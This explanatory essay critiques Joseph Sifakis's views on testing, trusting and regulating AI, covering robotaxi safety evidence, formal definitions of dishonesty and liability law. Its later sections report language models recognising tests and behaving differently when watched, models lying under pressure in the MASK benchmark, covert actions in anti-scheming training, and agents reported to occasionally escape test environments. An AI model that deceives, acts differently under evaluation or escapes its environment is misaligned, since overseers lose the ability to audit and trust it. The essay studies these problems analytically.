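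The braking rule is part of Apollo's conventional code, which points to a problem with Sifakis's citation. The simulator in the 2024 study gave the autopilots the other cars' positions, so the study didn't test any perception networks. The four autopilots also make their driving decisions largely with conventional software. The team acknowledged that the anomalies might simply come from "sloppy design", and recommended traditional methods for decision-making, with AI limited to perception. The 2025 study is much better evidence for his claim about AI, because all four end-to-end systems showed reversals, compared with only one of the four conventional systems.

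Neither study tested a commercial robotaxi, which may perform much better than the systems they did test. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic so that researchers can estimate crash rates. Autoware's planning software crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile in that simulator as an average human driver. No company could run a taxi service with that crash rate. The two studies give good reason not to take worst-case testing for granted, but they don't show how often a robotaxi makes these mistakes.

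### Waymo's record on real roads

The best evidence about a commercial system comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano, who works at Waymo, and colleagues compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles on real roads with those of human drivers. They divided crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell significantly. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

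Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance features.

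Sifakis has long objected to mileage as evidence of safety. In 2023 he criticised the claim that a system was safe because it had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, since nobody had shown how those miles related to real ones. 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思* (Chinese for "Turing Award winner Sifakis"), reports that he repeated the objection in October 2026, saying that simulated mileage means little unless we know which situations, weather and system configurations it covered. He added that driving safely in a limited area is different from driving safely anywhere, and that a car can perform each manoeuvre reliably and still fail when combining them.

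Sifakis is right about simulated miles. A simulator contains only the situations that its designers put in or that its traffic model produces, and someone has to show that these match the road. Real miles don't have this problem. A car that drives in Phoenix every day meets situations as often as they occur in Phoenix traffic, including awkward combinations of manoeuvres, so testers can estimate its crash rate there without a theory of coverage. Sifakis accepts this kind of sampling for vaccines.

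Li and colleagues also object that a car may avoid a crash through luck, an objection that could apply to real miles too. In their example, a car joins a main road without looking, at the same speed as the traffic. It still avoids a collision whenever its distance from the merging point differs from the other car's by more than 10 m. This is a good reason not to rely on a few successful trips, but a car that merged blindly would collide many times over 56.7 million miles.

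The record has other limits. It covers only the places where Waymo operates and the software it was running at the time, and the result depends on how well the researchers matched the human drivers to those roads. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate is below the human rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, so even with no fatal crashes it would not quite have reached that distance. Showing that a system meets Sifakis's own target of 10⁻⁸ would require about nine billion miles at 30 mph.

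Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. Sifakis cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, during which Waymo cars blocked roads. The case also shows a weakness in the calculation of hours, which assumes that failures are independent. If a thousand cars run the same software, a blackout tests all of them at once, and their combined mileage contains only one blackout.

The blackout matters even more for the "replacement test" that Sifakis proposed in 2023. A machine passes only if it succeeds in every case where the human it replaces would have succeeded. A lower crash rate can't establish this, because a car may avoid many human errors and still make a few that no human would. But the test is too strict as a condition for putting cars on the road, because it would keep out a car that prevented nine injuries for every new one it caused.

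### When a model suspects a test

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists auditing models before deployment among the forms of oversight that safety increasingly depends on. But a language model may be able to tell from its prompts that it is being audited, a difficulty that road statistics do not have.

In Sifakis's notation, the output depends on the context C as well as on the system S. Testers assume that the change from a test context to real use makes no relevant difference. That assumption fails if a model can recognise the test and responds differently because of it. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because their results will agree with one another, and so satisfy the reproducibility requirement, while misrepresenting how the model behaves in use. Measurements on the road revealed that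 ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, recognising laboratory emissions tests and cutting pollution only while they lasted.

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. Normally they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model classifies, say, 96% of the trials as likely tests, and this suppresses misbehaviour, only the other 40 trials are informative and the limit rises to about 7%. Even the higher limit assumes that those 40 trials are typical of real use.

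Even if a model suspects it is being tested, the tests could still be a fair guide if it had the same suspicion just as often in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore need to find out whether suspicion changes what the model does, for instance by making the same task look more or less like a test and comparing the results. They can also monitor the model in real use, as Waymo's researchers do with cars, though dishonest answers are much harder to notice than crashes.

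## Trust, responsibility and AI in critical decisions

Sifakis thinks that for some uses of AI, even perfect test results would not be enough to justify trust. Tests can reveal violations of behavioural properties, such as never colliding, which concern only a system's inputs and outputs. He thinks trust also requires cognitive properties, such as honesty and responsibility, which depend on what a system knows and how it decides. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis imagines an agent that asserts "The Earth is flat". Listeners can't tell whether it is lying or ignorant unless they know what it knows. Similarly, a driver may run a red light because she doesn't know the rule, or because she knows it but is in a hurry.

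### The driving test and the medical exam

Sifakis thinks an AI system obviously should not get a driving licence just because it passes the standard driving test. When a person passes, we assume, beyond what the test covered, that she has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend, and can make ethical judgements when something unforeseen happens. According to Sifakis, an AI with the same result has none of these abilities and has only matched a competent driver's outputs under controlled conditions.

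Sifakis expects that an AI could pass final medical exams as well as students do, but he would not let it practise because it would lack empathy, judgement, accountability and the ability to justify its decisions. We trust doctors partly because they know the rules and face punishment for breaking them, whereas "it does not make sense to put a machine in jail".

Neither pass would justify a licence, but there is a simpler reason than the one Sifakis gives. A short driving test works for people because long experience shows that those who pass can usually handle what the test left out. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of driver, so the same pass is much weaker evidence. More evidence about behaviour could fill the gap, as Waymo's road record partly does. Medical schools don't rely on exams alone either, since new doctors work under supervision for years.

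Sifakis also goes too far in claiming that the AI driver has none of the four abilities. Driving software routinely predicts where other cars and pedestrians will go, and in the same paper he credits AI agents with situational awareness "to some extent". But no amount of skill would make a machine accountable. A hospital or a manufacturer can take on that accountability instead.

### Formulas for dishonesty and irresponsibility

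Sifakis defines some cognitive properties in the notation of agent logics, which add terms such as "knows" to ordinary logic. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An agent x is dishonest if it asserts a statement p while knowing that p is false:

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

If p is "The Earth is flat", a liar meets both conditions and an ignorant agent meets only the first. For responsibility, let N be the norms stored in the agent's knowledge base, and let "right" be true when N permits an action a. The agent acts irresponsibly if it does a while knowing that N forbids it:

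does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

A third formula describes when an agent is not responsible for a forbidden act:

does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

The definition of dishonesty needs some changes. In standard logics of knowledge, an agent can know only what is true. Suppose a car dealer believes the gearbox is broken but tells the buyer it is fine, and by luck it is. He did not know that his statement was false, so he is not dishonest under the definition, though most people would say he is. Replacing "knows" with "believes" would fix this. The definition is also too broad, since an actor who announces on stage that he is the King of Denmark meets it without deceiving anyone.

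The third formula has a more serious flaw, because it excuses ignorance. In negligence cases, courts ask what a person ought to have known as well as what he did know. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, ignored warnings that it might catch fire, and argued that he had used his best judgement. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. Courts are even less willing to excuse ignorance of the law.

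Under the formula, a machine with no stored norms can never be irresponsible, because it can never know that an act is forbidden. A developer could therefore make an agent count as more responsible by deleting its rules. Changing "knows" to "knows or ought to know" would prevent this, but someone outside the system would have to set a standard of care, because an agent's own knowledge base doesn't establish what it ought to know. This is compatible with Sifakis's broader position that developers should answer for what their machines do, including what the machines do out of ignorance.

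### "Responsible", "aligned" and "ethical" AI

Sifakis objects to companies and researchers using these three words for current systems. Researchers judge these systems by their behaviour, but he holds that a responsible agent must also act with intent, understand the norms, answer for its actions and bear the consequences. Punishing a machine would only mean giving it negative scores in what he calls a "fictional value system". In *Testing System Intelligence*, he had already called alignment with human values "completely unfounded", because nobody understands how human volition arises or how people weigh competing values. He also required anyone who attributes a property to a system to define that property and say what evidence would refute the claim.

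Sifakis argues that much of the literature on AI ethics treats ordinary safety failures as moral ones. When a Tesla driver died after the company's Autopilot software failed to recognise a truck, he says, this was a safety failure and had nothing to do with an ethical choice. He takes the same view of chatbots that make racist remarks or explain how to build a bomb. If these were ethical failures, he argues, we would also have to call a computer's scheduling program unethical for dividing processor time unfairly.

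The Tesla example resembles a May 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a car on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. The car did not choose to sacrifice its driver. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Tesla's design, which let the driver take his attention off the road for long periods and use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. People made those design decisions, which can reasonably be judged ethically, so Sifakis's distinction works for the car but not for the company.

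His point about punishment is a good reason not to treat a machine as accountable, because a penalty deters only someone with something to lose. But it doesn't support what he says about honesty, because his definition of dishonesty doesn't mention punishment, and a person no penalty can reach may still be honest. If a machine can know and assert things, as his formula assumes, it can be honest or dishonest whether or not it can suffer.

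### Measuring and training honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, measures roughly what Sifakis defines as dishonesty. The researchers first asked a language model neutral questions to find out what it believed. They then pressured it to say something else, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the model's earlier answers, so simple errors did not count. Leading models often lied under this pressure, and larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

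Developers can also train for such properties. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the team found that this also reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

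Sifakis could reply that these are still behavioural tests. He writes in his March 2026 Athens slides that engineers cannot technically distinguish a system that lies from one that doesn't know. But courts cannot directly observe what a defendant knew either, so they infer it from emails, past statements and conduct. MASK relies on a similar inference, which interpretability research may eventually make it possible to check against the network's internals. The inference can be wrong, especially if a model also hides its beliefs when answering the neutral questions.

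Claims about a model's honesty can now be tested and refuted, and MASK refuted quite a few. Sifakis has a stronger case against the labels "responsible" and "ethical", because a lower rate of lying in one set of tests is not enough to justify applying them to a system without qualification.

### Rules for critical uses

In his Athens slides, Sifakis says that a machine's reliability should be in proportion to how critical its decisions are, and that people should be able to intervene safely when an autonomous system makes a mistake.

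Safe human intervention is difficult, as Sifakis explained in 2023. A driver prompted to take over from the autopilot may not have enough time. If she needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car travelling at 108 km/h will have covered 150 m. She may also override the autopilot at the wrong moment and cause an accident herself. The autopilot needs a way to keep the car safe without her until she is ready, such as slowing down and stopping.

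Sifakis's strictest rule, at the end of *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, is that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential unless someone can verify that it has the cognitive properties trust requires. He calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for some applications a "dangerous lure".

He believes that current AI systems don't allow such verification, so this rule could exclude nearly every critical use. Its plausibility depends on which properties a use requires. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system doesn't have to be honest, because only its behaviour matters, namely the advice it gives. The rule is much more plausible for a system that advises patients whether to have surgery, which has to be honest because patients usually can't check the advice.

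Sifakis discussed liability in an interview with The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, on 21 October 2026, at the launch of a research project on robotaxis run by the ride-hailing company Caocao. He said that companies should not use an unsafe system, and that developers and manufacturers must answer for any harm it causes. They can't excuse themselves by saying that the system was too clever or too hard to predict, or that it acted on its own. He also found it unacceptable for the people who build a system to decide whether it is safe, and he opposed assessment bodies set up by AI companies.

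Independent assessors may be hard to find. Sifakis himself said on Decoded that he works with industry teams on autonomous driving, telecommunications and financial systems. People who know enough to assess these systems often have such ties, so a regulator has to decide which are acceptable and give assessors access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

### Why he rejects a slowdown

In the same interview, Sifakis said the problem to solve is who bears responsibility, and he rejected slower technical progress as the remedy for safety problems. He accepted that groups of AI agents may find weaknesses in digital infrastructure better than people can, and that this is a real security risk. But he suspected companies of displaying such abilities to pressure the public and governments, a tactic he compared to blackmail.

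A day earlier, at a conference on sustainability, Sifakis said that talk of AI "evolving" by itself serves some companies' interests, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. He said it gives them an excuse to deploy systems beyond safe limits and lets developers shed responsibility. He acknowledged, however, that agents show signs of improving themselves, can write their own goals and occasionally escape from test environments.

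He also said that agents are strong at destructive tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, and weak at constructive ones. The claim about constructive tasks is hard to reconcile with AI's recent work in mathematics. His argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, because developers should answer for capable systems as well as incapable ones.

Liability has a limit that Sifakis doesn't address in either report. A company can pay only what it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company worth $10 billion deploys a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million, because it can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns. Fear of lawsuits would give it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent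 the damage. For harms that large, courts act too late, so a government would need rules that apply beforehand.

Sifakis says companies must not use unsafe systems. If governments enforced this rule strictly, it would slow deployment considerably, though he doesn't want to slow research. People who favour a slowdown also worry about research, because a dangerous system could cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

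### An explicit store of goals and norms

Sifakis proposes redesigning AI agents so that their cognitive properties can be checked. In his architecture, neural networks interpret images, sounds and text, and an explicit knowledge base holds the agent's goals, norms, values and picture of the world. Three modules share this knowledge base.

A self-driving car approaching a red light shows how these modules would work. The perception module recognises the light, checks the result against stored knowledge, such as the car being near a junction, and records the light in the knowledge base. The reactive module works out what could happen next, alternating between the car's possible actions and the possible responses of everything around it. It searches for a plan that keeps the car safe whatever the others do and still lets it reach its destination. Stored norms rule out driving through the light,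 and stored values settle smaller conflicts, such as how sharply to brake. The proactive module monitors the car's own condition. If the battery drops below 15%, it compares charging stations and gives the reactive module a new goal.

An inspector could then evaluate the formulas for dishonesty and irresponsibility by consulting the knowledge base. If it contains the rule about red lights and records that the light was red, the car counts as having known that driving on was forbidden.

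The design has serious problems, several of which Sifakis points out himself. The number of possible futures grows exponentially. Three actions and three responses at each step give nine continuations, and ten steps give about 3.5 billion. Finding the relevant knowledge is also difficult. Citing studies from 2025, he says that language models translate ordinary requests into database queries with less than 90% accuracy. Even at 90%, ten queries in a row would all be correct only 35% of the time, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Newer models may do better, but long chains of steps still need very low error rates.

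The Tesla crash also suggests that an explicit knowledge base can't guarantee that the facts in it are right, even though it makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect. If the perception network misses a truck, the knowledge base will record a clear road. The car can then follow every stored rule and still hit the truck, and the inspector will find only that the knowledge base had no record of it. Sifakis describes the use of explicit knowledge to make up for weak safety guarantees as "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution".

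### Treatments that nobody can explain

The strongest objection to Sifakis comes from medicine. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rightly use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Careful evidence that a treatment helps patients justifies its use. London therefore thinks it is a mistake to choose an explainable AI system over a more accurate one that nobody can explain.

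He adds that a plausible explanation can mislead. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial illustrates this. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. The mechanism made sense, and the drugs did suppress them. But when researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

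Sifakis has a good answer, because he already accepts vaccine trials as statistical evidence. He objects that nobody knows how to sample the situations an AI system will meet. A drug trial tests one drug, at a set dose, for a stated condition. Next year's aspirin will be the same molecule, but a developer may have changed the network by then, and a hospital may feed it images from a new scanner. Doctors can also usually watch a patient's response and stop the treatment, while nobody has time to intervene when a self-driving car is half a second from a crash.

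This answer works better against some uses of AI than others. Researchers could run a proper trial of a fixed network that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, and measure whether patients do better. If patients do better, Sifakis has little reason to reject the network just because nobody can explain it. London himself would limit such systems to the tasks researchers have validated them for. A general chatbot that answers any medical question has no such limits, so one trial would cover very little of what it does. London's argument also doesn't support licensing an AI for passing a medical exam, since an exam doesn't measure what happens to patients.

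### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to meeting Sifakis's demand that developers pay for harm. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It works through national laws, so victims depend on their own country having passed one.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, the manufacturer is liable even if the victim can't show that anyone was careless. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it can't use the excuse that Sifakis objects to. Opacity is also less useful to the defendant, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence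 and can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

However, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is stricter than Sifakis's third formula, because the company's own ignorance is no excuse. But a company could try to use his argument that engineers have no adequate way to test a neural network to claim that no one could have found the fault. Countries can remove this defence for some products, and Sifakis's position gives them a reason to do so for AI. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business.

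Illinois has gone further on independent assessment than Sifakis's general criticism of American self-regulation would suggest. In July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The audits apply to model developers, not to every hospital or taxi company that uses AI. Annual audits also differ from the approval before use that Sifakis's strictest rule implies, because a company may release several models between audits.
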